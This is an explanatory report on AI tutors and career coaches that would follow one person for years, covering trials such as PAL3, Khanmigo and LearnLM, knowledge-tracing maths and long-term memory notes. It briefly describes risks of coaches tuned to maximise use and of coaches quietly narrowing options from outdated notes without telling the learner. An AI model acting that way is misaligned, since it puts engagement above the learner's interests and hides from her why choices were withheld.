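# Lifelong Learning Coaches: How AI Tutors and Career Advisers Could Adapt to a Person over Years, and the Risks of Long-Term Influence

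## What a lifelong learning coach is and what exists today

A lifelong learning coach ("the coach") is an AI agent that tutors or advises one person over years and keeps information about them between sessions. It would both teach people skills and advise them on which skills and careers to pursue, two jobs that schools and employers mostly keep separate. As of late 2026, no product does all of this, but companies and research groups have built parts of it, some of which have very large numbers of users.

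Most current designs use a language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language model can explain photosynthesis to a child or criticise a job application, but by itself it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The software around it provides continuity by saving notes and adding them to the model's input when the person returns. The stored notes, results and summaries make up the long-term record. The coach uses that record to build a learner model, its current estimates of what the person knows, can do, prefers and aims at.

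A homework chatbot can answer a pupil's question without knowing anything about their past work. Course-bound tutoring programs do keep a learner model, often a more detailed one than a chatbot has, but it covers only one syllabus. In *AI Grand Challenges for Education* (2013), Woolf, Lane and colleagues complained that developers tended to build a new learner model for every system, so one program's model of a student was of no use to the next.

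The coach compares less well with a human mentor. In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer recounts how critics of Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the American nonprofit Khan Academy, argued that a chatbot cannot draw on a relationship with the student or open or close a conversation as tactfully as even an average tutor. A mentor also notices much that a coach's logs don't record. But mentors are scarce and expensive, and their scarcity is the main reason people want a coach.

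### One learner at 12, 19 and 41

Marit, an invented person, is 12 and learning fractions and ratios. The curriculum sets the subject, and she learns through short exercises with quick correction. Adults set the goals, with her teacher deciding what the class does this week and her parents deciding how much screen time she gets. Existing products reflect this division of authority. Marit is a year too young for ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, and which lets parents who link their account to their child's switch on a tutoring mode and set quiet hours, according to KOAA's *ChatGPT for Teens adds study tools, parental controls*.

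At 19 she is training as an electronics technician. She now needs long practice at diagnosing faults, and review because she forgets material in the months between courses. She chose the trade herself, but an examining body defines competence in it and an employer decides whether to hire her. Her parents no longer have parental controls, and she may well prefer that nobody sees the mistakes she made at 12.

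At 41, she has repaired control systems for two decades, and her employer is closing the site. She wants to know whether to retrain, and for what. No syllabus covers that question, and most of the evidence about her abilities lies in work that no tutoring program ever marked. The useful method is closer to a long conversation about options, costs and what she could stand to do every day. The goal is hers in principle, but her employer may pay for the course and want a say in it, and her family will live with the result. Woolf and colleagues noted that mature learners have more experience and are better able to reflect on themselves, which ought to change how a system deals with them.

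The record also goes out of date. A note that Marit struggles with ratios helps her teacher during the term it is written. If the note is still on file 29 years later, it could skew the career advice she gets, and she might never learn why certain options did not come up.

### The working loop

Whatever her age, the coach would work by repeating one cycle: observe, update the learner model, choose an action, act, receive feedback.

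Suppose that Marit, at 12, adds 3/4 and 1/8 and writes 4/12. The coach observes the answer, and perhaps how long she took. Adding the tops and bottoms separately gives 4/12, so the coach lowers its estimate that she can add fractions with different denominators, say from 60 to 40 per cent, and raises its estimate that she has this misconception. It then uses its teaching policy, the rule for selecting its next action based on the learner model, to choose between a hint, a worked example, an easier problem, or silence while she looks again. It shows her a bar cut into eighths. She tries 1/2 plus 1/8 and gets 5/8. Her answer helps the coach judge both what she knows and whether the drawing was a good choice.

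These cycles run at different speeds. Woolf and colleagues adopted tutoring researcher Kurt VanLehn's distinction between an inner loop, which handles the steps within a problem, and an outer loop, which selects the next task. A lifelong coach would also need a much slower cycle, in which it would make suggestions about courses, jobs and goals and receive feedback on them years later or not at all.

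Whether feedback counts as a sign of success depends on the objective, which is the quantity that developers train or tune a system to increase, such as test scores, user ratings or continued use. It also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the coach counts the consequences of an action. Walking Marit through a nearly identical problem looks excellent over a horizon of one question, since she will get the next one right, but the same habit may look poor over a school year.

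### From the Primer to PAL3

In October 2008 researchers met at the University of Southern California for a workshop on lifelong learning companions. Their shared reference point was the Primer in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, a fictional interactive book that teaches a girl named Nell as she grows up. In the opening slides, *Intelligent Lifelong Learning Companions*, Lane and Gomboc (2008) listed what a real Primer would need. It would need vast knowledge and strong reasoning, and it would have to draw out a person's needs and desires, monitor their growth, learn their individual traits, give emotional support, maintain a relationship and "be perceived as indispensable". The last requirement seems at odds with the aim of teaching people to manage without help. Lane and Gomboc did ask whether all of the list was true, and whether there are lines between helper, teacher and adviser.

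The participants did not expect quick results. Lane and Gomboc quoted two of them, McCalla and Greer, as saying that the full Primer would have to wait until "after AI is solved". VanLehn worried about the labour of encoding subject knowledge by hand. Language models have since removed much of that labour, which is why the idea looks practical again. They have helped less with the items about knowing one person over time.

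In *Lost fragments from the Diamond Age*, Kay (2008) criticised the Primer as inscrutable and in control, and proposed instead a lifelong learner model that the learner controls. She also asked whether Nell's Primer should be allowed to talk to Nell's mother, maths teacher or employer, a question that Marit's three ages illustrate.

In their 2013 article, Woolf and colleagues turned the ambition into a research agenda of five grand challenges for AI in education. Two of these were providing a mentor for every learner and supporting lifelong and "lifewide" learning, meaning learning throughout life and in all parts of it. The other three concerned 21st-century skills, the use of interaction data, and universal access to global classrooms. Woolf and colleagues conceded that schools and homes consistently used very few AI learning systems. They also expected that persistent systems might come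 to know learners better than the learners know themselves, and presented this as a benefit. They set aside policy questions as beyond their scope.

The US Navy funded the most direct attempt to build a lifelong learning coach. According to a project page, *Projects*, the motive was that smaller crews would leave fewer senior sailors free to guide new arrivals. *Designing a Personal Assistant for Life-Long Learning (PAL3)* (Swartout, Nye and colleagues, 2016) states the long-term goal as an agent that accompanies a learner throughout a career. The first prototype addressed a smaller problem. Navy electronics technicians wait six weeks to six months between two levels of schooling, and they forget what they learned while doing unrelated work. PAL3 kept a persistent record of each sailor's scores, estimated how much the sailor had forgotten, and recommended what to study next from a library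 of videos, web pages and tutoring exercises. A robot-like character delivered the suggestions. In early versions it teased the sailors, who enjoyed this at first but later found it snarky, so the designers limited the teasing to lapses in an otherwise good performance.

Swartout and colleagues built a guide that could direct people to existing material instead of building another tutoring program, because such programs are expensive and narrow in scope. The next section discusses the controlled trial with sailors that followed.

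### What people can use in late 2026

PAL3 is still in development as a phone and tablet app. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Personal Assistant for Life Long Learning (PAL3)* lists versions for electronics, leadership, suicide prevention and AI skills. Two of them are being evaluated for use by service members, and a wider public release is still only planned.

Far more people will meet something coach-like inside a general assistant. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. ChatGPT has a memory and a study mode, which guides a student through a problem with questions and hints. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode may draw on memory of the person's learning goals, preferred style of explanation and earlier topics, if their settings allow it. Of everything on the market, this combination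 comes closest to the definition at the start of this section.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a free college planning tool* describes College Planner, which eligible American teenagers can use from 1 December 2026. The tool keeps a list of the colleges a student is considering, tracks deadlines and financial aid, schedules weekly updates, and lets the student share a read-only copy with parents or counsellors. OpenAI presents it as help with logistics and leaves the choice of college to students, families and counsellors, according to Financial Express' *ChatGPT for Teens*. Logistics and choice may be hard to keep separate, because a tool that researches colleges and finds scholarships will affect which colleges a student looks at.

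An older career tool from the PAL3 group, CareerFair.ai, lets students ask questions and get recorded answers from sixteen real professionals. Among 138 college students surveyed before and after using it, intent to take science and technology courses rose. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it measures a change in what people want, which few studies of tutors attempt.

Governments are also involved, though their programmes have more modest aims than providing a coach for every citizen. OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* describes work with governments and education systems across Europe, the Middle East and Africa that emphasises teacher support, AI literacy and independent learning.

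Most of these descriptions come from the companies that make the products. Punto Informatico's *College Planner di ChatGPT* reports that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for families, judged ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it still did children's homework and failed to alert parents when it should have.

### Khanmigo and the problem of use

Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and designed it to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. Sal Khan, the founder, predicted that AI would bring perhaps the biggest positive transformation in education's history. Three years later he told Chalkbeat that for many students the tutor had been "a non-event" because they hardly used it. He compared it to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to come over. Kristen DiCerbo,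 the organisation's chief learning officer, said students are not good at asking questions, and a chatbot can only respond to what they ask.

Khan Academy's own report, *Learning in the Open*, says that Khanmigo averages 269,000 interactions on a weekday and has had more than 108 million since launch, but that only about 15 per cent of the students who have access engage with it.

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who receives a treatment, so that any difference in the groups' results comes from the treatment or from chance. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran one for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with students about Marit's age who were behind in maths. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes.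 The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which included other maths software.

They report the result as an effect size, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The gain averaged about 0.06 in a school year across all students assigned to the programme by the draw, and 0.08 in the second year. The estimated gain was 0.14 for a student who took part throughout the second year. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Human tutoring programmes average roughly 0.3, enough to reach about the 62nd percentile, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per student per year, compared with about $15 for this programme.

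Khan, writing for Khan Academy, prefers to anchor on the 0.14 and points out that the comparison students had educational software as well. That is fair as far as it goes. It does not show that the AI did anything, since Oreopoulos and Low find that the gains match what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice with no AI at all. Their design delivered the practice and the tutor together, so they cannot exclude some contribution from the tutor. The message records from the second year make a large one unlikely. Although 96 per cent of students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median student sent nothing on two-thirds of practice days and turned to it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. (The 96 per cent and Khan Academy's 15 per cent are compatible. The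 trial counted a single message, from students in timetabled sessions.)

In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan disputes the conclusion that AI tutoring failed and says his remark was about the first version. The redesigned Khanmigo offers little more than a hint until a student has tried a problem, and it appears automatically after a wrong answer (Barshay, 2026, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*). The redesign reached schools after the trial had ended. Oreopoulos and Low report that, in a separate experiment in a single class, AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but the gain on a test one week later was small and imprecisely estimated.

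Low use is a problem for a coach meant to last for decades, because a student who seldom writes to the tutor gets little help from it and gives it little to learn from. Low use also gives developers a strong reason to tune the coach to increase use, which is a different goal from helping the student learn.

### How much of the loop exists

Observing a learner works within a single product. Khan Academy logs every answer, and in the Tennessee trial it also imported students' scores from the district's tests. No comparable system combines data from Marit's school, technical college and employer.

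Updating the learner model works for narrow skills with right and wrong answers. Khan Academy is piloting a version of Khanmigo that receives the student's mastery of a skill and its prerequisites. General assistants mostly store notes, which may record that someone "is studying circuits" but not how well they can work with them. The notes are also not fully reliable. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, long-term accuracy rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that the memory can draw on.

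Existing teaching policies are fairly crude. At its launch, study mode consisted of written instructions to the model, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would produce some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations. Khanmigo's new rule, to give a hint before the student attempts a problem and help after an error, is explicit but covers only the problem on the screen. Language models have made the most difference to the acting step, because they can explain, question and rephrase in ordinary language at almost no cost per exchange.

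AI tutors are currently improved using only short-term feedback. Khan Academy tracks "next-item correctness", which is whether a student can solve the next problem alone. In one 12-day product test across 1.35 million tutoring threads, Khan Academy says it cut Khanmigo's response time by 0.3 seconds. A coach that suggests goals, tracks how they turn out over years and adjusts its advice to later users is still only a proposal. The experiment that Oreopoulos and Low believe is the largest and longest on an AI tutor in public schools lasted two school years.

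## Estimating what a learner knows and choosing the next lesson

A coach cannot directly observe whether Marit understands fractions. It can only infer this from her answers, which may be right by luck or wrong through carelessness. Knowledge tracing therefore uses a sequence of answers to estimate the probability that a learner has mastered a skill. The teaching policy then uses that probability to pick the next exercise, hint or review. Researchers have worked on both for decades, nearly always in programs that teach one subject for weeks or months.

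### Knowledge tracing, one answer at a time

The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994. It treats each skill as either learned or unlearned, with nothing in between, as *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of the field, explains. The method needs four numbers for each skill, which developers can estimate from the answer logs of earlier students with software such as the library in *pyBKT* (2021):

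- P(L), the probability that the learner has mastered the skill
- S, the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from someone who has mastered it
- G, the probability that someone who has not mastered it guesses correctly
- T, the probability that someone who has not mastered it learns it at a given attempt

Suppose the coach puts the chance that Marit can add fractions with different denominators at 0.40, as it did after her first mistake. Let S be 0.10, G 0.20 and T 0.15. She could get the next question right in two ways. Either she knows the method and doesn't slip (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36), or she doesn't know it and guesses well (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). The model therefore expects a correct answer 48 per cent of the time. If she does answer correctly, the probability that she has mastered the skill becomes 0.36 / 0.48, or 0.75. In general:

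P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

Marit may also have learned something by doing the question, so the model adds a learning step:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + [1 − P(L | answer)] × T

That takes her from 0.75 to 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.04 / 0.52, or 0.08, and the learning step would then have raised it to 0.22. This increase to 0.22 comes entirely from the assumption that 15 per cent of learners who lack the skill pick it up at each attempt, not from anything Marit did.

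A second correct answer would bring her to 0.95, which a program might well count as mastery. Two answers are limited evidence, and the estimate depends on the accuracy of the four numbers used to calculate it. The model's assumptions are also crude. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model treats all questions on one skill as equally hard and every skill as independent of the others. Marit's progress with fractions therefore doesn't change her estimate for ratios. The model's advantage is that a teacher can read and question every number in it.

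### Forgetting

The standard model does not account for forgetting. If Marit's estimate reaches 0.95 at age 12 and she never adds fractions again, it will still be 0.95 when she is 41. Later versions, such as the one in *StanBKT* (2026), include a probability of going from learned back to unlearned, but they apply it once per question, whether the gap between questions is a minute or a year.

A simple way to bring in the calendar is to give each skill a half-life h, the time in which the chance of recalling it falls by half. After a time t without practice:

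recall probability = 2^(−t/h)

After 90 days, a skill with a half-life of 30 days falls to 0.125 of its original level, while one with a half-life of 365 days is still at about 0.84. An old mastery estimate is therefore nearly useless unless the coach knows roughly what the half-life is. If the coach considers those two half-lives equally likely, Marit's estimate of 0.95 in June drops to about 0.46 in September, close to a coin toss. A correct answer to one new question would raise it to about 0.79, and a wrong answer would lower it to about 0.10, before any learning step. Asking takes a minute, and a coach that doesn't ask may build a term's work on something she no longer knows.

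The shape of the forgetting curve also matters over decades. With a half-life, the learner loses the same share of what remains in every period. In *Forgetting of Foreign-Language Skills*, Ridgeway, Mozer and Bowles examined 125,000 people who learned Spanish with the Rosetta Stone software and took a second test on each lesson after varying gaps. The learners' forgetting fitted a power function, in which the share lost per period is large at first and then shrinks.

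*Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review* (Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues, 2014) cites older research finding that medical students forget 25 to 35 per cent of their basic science after one year, more than half by the next year, and 80 to 85 per cent after 25 years. A half-life formula fitted to a 30 per cent loss in the first year predicts that about 0.01 per cent remains after 25 years. A power function fitted to the same loss, (1 + t)^(−0.51) with t in years, predicts 19 per cent, which is within the reported range, although it predicts too little loss at two years. By the time Marit is 41, a coach using the half-life formula would treat her school maths as almost entirely forgotten, while one using standard knowledge tracing would treat all of it as retained.

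### Scheduling review

Recalling something successfully usually slows the forgetting that follows, so reviews can get further apart. Suppose the coach schedules a review whenever predicted recall falls to 0.80, and each success doubles the half-life. Starting from a half-life of 30 days, the first review comes after about 10 days, and the next five follow at gaps of 19, 39, 77, 155 and 309 days. Six short reviews cover the first 20 months, and the seventh isn't due for another 20 months. The doubling is an assumption, and real skills will differ.

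Even at that rate, the reviews pile up. Marit will acquire thousands of skills and won't spend every evening refreshing them all, so a coach that works with her for years has to decide what to let her forget. That decision depends on what she will need, and therefore on her goals.

The best classroom evidence for personalised review comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who worked with 179 American eighth-graders learning Spanish over one semester. Their flash-card software randomly divided each student's vocabulary among three schedules with equal numbers of reviews. One reviewed the current chapter, as students tend to do on their own, and another reviewed the previous chapter. The third was personalised, using each item's difficulty, the student's ability and the history of past attempts to select the items the student was predicted to gain most from reviewing. On an exam 28 days after the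 semester ended, students remembered 16.5 per cent more of the items on the personalised schedule than of those on the current-chapter schedule, and 10.0 per cent more than of those on the previous-chapter schedule.

Part of that gain may come from wider spacing between reviews rather than from personalisation. The personalised schedule left an average of 4.7 days between reviews of an item, compared with 1.7 days for the one-week schedule, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two effects. Review software also does not always help. In a randomised experiment in an open online course, a system that sent learners quiz questions from earlier units had no significant effect on what they retained.

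The PAL3 trial is closer to the situation a lifelong coach would face, because the Navy sailors were waiting between electronics courses and nobody was making them study. Researchers gave PAL3 to a randomly chosen group on a tablet for one month and tested everyone at the start, middle and end. The sailors without PAL3 forgot material, as expected. Those with it showed no significant loss overall, even though most of their use came in the first week and fewer took part as time went on.

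Although the average stayed flat, what the sailors with PAL3 knew changed a good deal. They forgot some things but learned enough elsewhere to make up for it. A technician who learns more about one kind of circuit still lacks what she has forgotten about another, so the coach has to track skills separately. The trial compared having PAL3 with not having it, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the program's choice of material and how much from doing any study at all.

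### Can a coach learn how fast someone forgets?

All of this scheduling depends on a forgetting rate, which a coach would have to estimate from ordinary use. *MemoryKT* (2025) proposes a separate forgetting curve for each student and each concept, which seems to suit a coach that knows one person well. But there is reason to doubt that the data can support separate curves for each student, since Ridgeway and colleagues found that the rate of forgetting varied across lessons but not across students.

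A more basic problem is that a model's fitted forgetting rates may not measure forgetting. In the preprint *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) built a model in which practice raises mastery and time lowers it, then fitted it to large sets of real practice logs. The fitted forgetting rates looked convincing because they closely followed the difficulty of the topics (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). But the correlation remained when the researchers scrambled the order of the answers, which should have destroyed any trace of forgetting, and when they removed the real timestamps.

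The explanation lies in the model's equations. When a learner practises steadily, mastery settles at a level where gains and losses balance, so the model can reproduce a low success rate on a topic simply by giving it a high forgetting rate. The rate labelled "forgetting" therefore measures how often people get the topic wrong. Kostanian and Beklaryan recovered the true rates exactly on simulated learners whose practice included planned rests and periods devoted to one concept at a time. The real logs lacked this pattern of practice, and more data of the same kind would not have supplied it.

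Some widely used data cannot show how fast people forget. *DrawOffer* (2026), which concerns career support, also tested knowledge-tracing models on a standard collection of school maths answers. The software it used supplied no real times for the answers, so it spaced them one minute apart and declined to use the results as evidence about forgetting. To measure how fast Marit forgets, a coach will need to leave some skills unpractised on purpose and test them later, and it should tell her it is doing so.

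### Rules, bandits and plans

Even with an estimate, the coach has to choose what to do next while unsure what the learner knows. The simplest teaching policy is a fixed rule, such as giving another problem until the estimate reaches 0.95 and showing a worked example after two wrong answers in a row. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, but its designer has to know in advance what works, and the rule doesn't improve with experience.

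Bandit methods are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and the problem of deciding which machine to play when nobody knows which pays best. Suppose the learner's next answer was correct after 12 of 20 worked examples and after 3 of 4 hints. Hints look better, at 75 per cent against 60, but they have been tried only four times. A bandit method keeps trying both and uses the better one more often as results come in. In a common version, Thompson sampling, the program randomly draws a plausible success rate for each action, given the results so far, and takes the action with the highest draw. Actions with few results have a wide range of plausible rates, so the program still sometimes chooses them.

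A basic bandit algorithm scores each action only by its immediate result. This is based on the assumption that today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's problem, which fits teaching badly because teaching is supposed to change the learner.

Planning over a hidden state takes later consequences into account. The program assigns a probability to each possible description of the learner and works out where different sequences of lessons would probably lead. It can then choose a hard problem that Marit will probably fail today but that will leave her better off next week, or a diagnostic question that improves its next ten choices without teaching her anything. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which has two possible states, is the simplest way to track these probabilities.

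Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a planner that chooses problems for students in a Python programming course. It describes a student by their performance at the start of a module, the highest level they could reach by solving every problem, and how fast they improve. After each problem, the planner gives more weight to the possible descriptions that better fit what the student did. Beginners' code almost never runs the first time, so standard knowledge tracing, which relies on right and wrong answers, would estimate that no student ever masters anything. The planner therefore also uses a language model's estimates of how many serious attempts the student made and whether their chat messages sought an explanation or just the answer. To choose which of four difficulty levels comes next, it simulates many sequences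 of problems, finds the one with the best predicted performance at the end, and gives the student only the first problem in that sequence. It then repeats the process with the new evidence.

### Adaptive order against fixed order

Chung and colleagues tested the planner in a five-month course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025. All the students had the same lectures and chatbot, which withheld answers until a student had made an effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to receive problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard within each module, and the other half to receive them in an order chosen by the planner. They analysed 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some whose programme was not comparable. The final exam was on paper, with no devices allowed.

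The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.28, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly substantial. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008).

It is less clear why the adaptive order worked. Both groups finished about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group practised for about an hour per module and the other group for half an hour or less, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. Chung and colleagues found in a statistical analysis that the extra time and attempts account for essentially the whole gain. They caution that they did not randomise engagement, so something else could have caused both the engagement and the gain. If they are right, the planner helped mainly by keeping students working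 on problems they found worth the effort, and a much simpler rule might have done the same. The trial supports adapting the order, but it had no group with a simpler adaptive rule, so it does not show whether the elaborate planning was necessary.

The claim that drew attention was that a gain of 0.15 standard deviations equals six to nine months of schooling. The arithmetic is correct. Chung and colleagues assume that students in a high-performing school system gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, so a gain of 0.15 would take six to nine months. They take the approach from *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), a World Bank paper that estimated a year of schooling at 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. At those slower rates, the same gain would look bigger, at about nine to twelve months.

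Evans and Yuan derived their conversion rates from the reading scores of adults in five low- and middle-income countries, by comparing people who had spent more years at school with people who had spent fewer. A standard deviation on that test is a different quantity from a standard deviation on the final exam of a Python course, and one may not convert into the other. Chung herself told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". It is better to report the result as 0.15 standard deviations on one exam at the end of one course. The students had also volunteered for a certificate that could help them get into college, and the paper, a draft from March 2026, had not been peer reviewed as of the report's publication.

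### Fading help

A teaching policy also decides how much help to give with each problem. Fading means withdrawing that help in steps. For Marit and the sum 2/3 + 1/4, it might go like this:

1. The coach shows the whole solution: twelfths as the common denominator, then 8/12 and 3/12, then 11/12. It asks her why it chose twelfths.
2. On a similar sum, it does everything except the final addition, which she does.
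3. On the next, it gives only the common denominator. She converts the fractions and adds them.
4. She does a whole problem, and can ask for a hint after she has tried.
5. Some days later she meets a sum of this kind among problems of other kinds, with no help at all.

The learner moves on a step when she succeeds and back a step when she makes repeated mistakes. The last step matters most for measuring how well she performs without help, but it is the easiest to leave out because she is more likely to fail it.

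Fading should depend on the learner because the same help can be good for one person and bad for another. Novices usually learn more from complete worked examples than from solving problems from scratch. As learners gain skill, this advantage shrinks and can become a disadvantage, an effect researchers call expertise reversal. The usual explanation is that novices have too much to keep in mind at once and an example reduces that load, while someone who already has a method has to reconcile it with an explanation she doesn't need, which takes attention. At 41, Marit might find a beginner's walkthrough of a control circuit slower and more confusing than the bare diagram, even though it was just what she needed at 19.

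The right kind of help also depends on the material. In *Different goals imply different methods*, Koedinger, Rau and McLaughlin (2023) argue that memorising facts and understanding general principles call for different teaching methods. A policy tuned on Spanish vocabulary may therefore work badly for teaching fault-finding.

Help also weakens the evidence that knowledge tracing relies on. Marit solved 1/2 + 1/8 just after the coach had shown her a bar cut into eighths. If 70 per cent of pupils who haven't mastered the skill would still get the sum right with such a picture, the guess probability would be 0.70 instead of 0.20. Her correct answer would then raise the estimate that she has mastered the skill from 0.40 to only 0.46, whereas an unaided answer would have raised it to 0.75. A coach that ignores this difference will overestimate her mastery and move on too soon. AI help can also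 leave people less able to work alone, which the section on dependence discusses.

### Help after a mistake

A British trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for tutoring, clearly shows the difference between succeeding with help and succeeding later. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on the seven-week trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools using Eedi's maths platform. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. Pupils were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of help: 91 received a hint written in advance, and 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat session, the platform chose at random whether a human would write the messages alone or check drafts written by LearnLM. The tutors sent 76.4 per cent of the drafts unchanged or with one or two characters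 changed, and a review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

| Help the pupil received | Same question right on retry | First question of next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

When pupils retried a question, those tutored by a human or by LearnLM outperformed those given a hint by more than 25 percentage points. On the first question of the next topic, the lead over the hint fell to 4.5 points for human tutors and 10 for LearnLM. A developer who judged the system by retries would greatly overestimate how well it prepared pupils for the next topic.

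LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is promising but uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The model also worked with a qualified teacher who could overrule it. Of the teachers' edits, 44.3 per cent concerned pacing, often because the model kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. The teachers caught these failures to fade support, and the trial does not show what would have happened without them.

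It is also unclear how much a memory of the pupil contributed. In The 74's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), Bibi Groot of Eedi credited the result to detailed information on what each pupil had covered, mastered and struggled with over the previous 20 weeks. But the LearnLM Team report that the model received information including the question, the wrong answer and the likely misconception, and nothing about past tutoring sessions. One tutor complained that the model couldn't greet a pupil it had already helped twice. The trial did not compare tutoring with and without a history, so it cannot show whether the history helped. It also could not measure the cumulative effect of having one tutor for seven weeks, let alone for years, because the same pupils switched between human and AI sessions.

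### From months to years

These trials lasted between one month and one semester, which is long for this field. Chung and colleagues examined a review of ChatGPT's effect on learning in which 31 of 44 studies lasted eight weeks or less. Using the methods over a working life raises problems that a bigger trial of the same length would not reveal.

One is that the models become less accurate over time. Lee and colleagues trained several knowledge-tracing models on one school year of data from an online learning platform and tested them on later years, up to four years on. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC fell for every model, by only about 0.03 for Bayesian knowledge tracing, which had about 2,000 adjustable numbers, and by about 0.17 for the most complex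 model, which had 12.4 million. Lee and colleagues had kept the exercises broadly similar across the years, so the loss came largely from changes in the pupils and how they used the platform. A new curriculum would presumably increase the loss.

Developers can retrain a model every year, but then a jump in the estimate of Marit's skill may come from the new model rather than a change in her ability. The skills she needs also change, so by the time she is 41, the coach may accurately estimate how well she repairs a type of controller that nobody makes any more.

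Another problem is that a lifelong coach would have few repeated measurements to learn from. The planner in Taipei typically had 15 problems per module for each student. Lindsey and colleagues had almost 600,000 practice attempts. They could predict one student's memory from a handful of answers because many others were studying the same words in the same months. An adult who has spent 20 years at one plant has few such peers, and she may change career only once or twice. In *Towards an Integrative Educational Recommender for Lifelong Learners*, Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) found little work on modelling a wide range of skills over long periods. Most existing work relied on test answers for a narrow set of skills.

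Skills with no answer key are the hardest to estimate. The LearnLM Team say that their maths results offer limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature, where pupils interpret and argue. Much of Marit's work at 41 requires skills of this kind, such as explaining a fault to a worried manager or judging when a repair isn't worth the money. PAL3 tracks past experience and career goals as well as knowledge, according to USC ICT's *PAL3* (2023), but the sailors' trial tested them on electronics.

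When there are no right answers to score, developers use substitutes. Bulathwela and colleagues predicted whether people would keep watching a lecture from what they had watched before. Their model scored 0.677 on a standard accuracy measure, against 0.640 for a simple rule based on average past engagement. However, a person can watch a lecture to the end and learn nothing. A language model could instead grade Marit's explanation of the fault, but its mistakes would then have the same effect as slips and guesses. If it misjudges 30 per cent of good explanations and 30 per cent of bad ones, a favourable grade raises an estimate of 0.40 only to 0.61. Where experts disagree about what a good explanation is, nobody can measure the grader's error rate, so the coach has no sound way to decide how far the grade should move its estimate.

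## Keeping a record of one person for years

Much of what a coach would know about Marit at 41 would be notes with no probability attached, such as "enjoys training apprentices" or "doesn't want to work nights", picked up in conversation over many years. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates memory about the user, such as goals and preferences, from memory of the agent's own experience. A coach would need both, to remember what Marit wants and which explanations have worked with her.

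### The life of one note

Suppose Marit, at 19, tells the coach that she only wants jobs near her parents. Her father is ill that year, and she mentions this too.

The coach first has to decide whether to write anything down. *Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgeMem, a system in which the language model makes that decision itself. It can add, update or delete long-term notes. It can also retrieve notes into the current conversation, summarise parts of that conversation, and filter out what is irrelevant. Here the coach adds a note: "User only wants jobs near her parents."

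As notes pile up, the coach condenses them from time to time. Its summary of the year might describe Marit as "home-oriented, prefers local work" and leave out her father's illness, so that a decision about one difficult year reads like part of her character. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes summarising as irreversible and often lossy. Unless the coach has kept the original conversation, it cannot recover the reason for her decision.

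Three years later, Marit asks which employers to apply to. Most agents search their notes by similarity. Software turns the question and each note into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the agent retrieves the notes that most closely match the question. Here the coach will probably retrieve the note about local jobs and leave out firms in other cities without telling her why.

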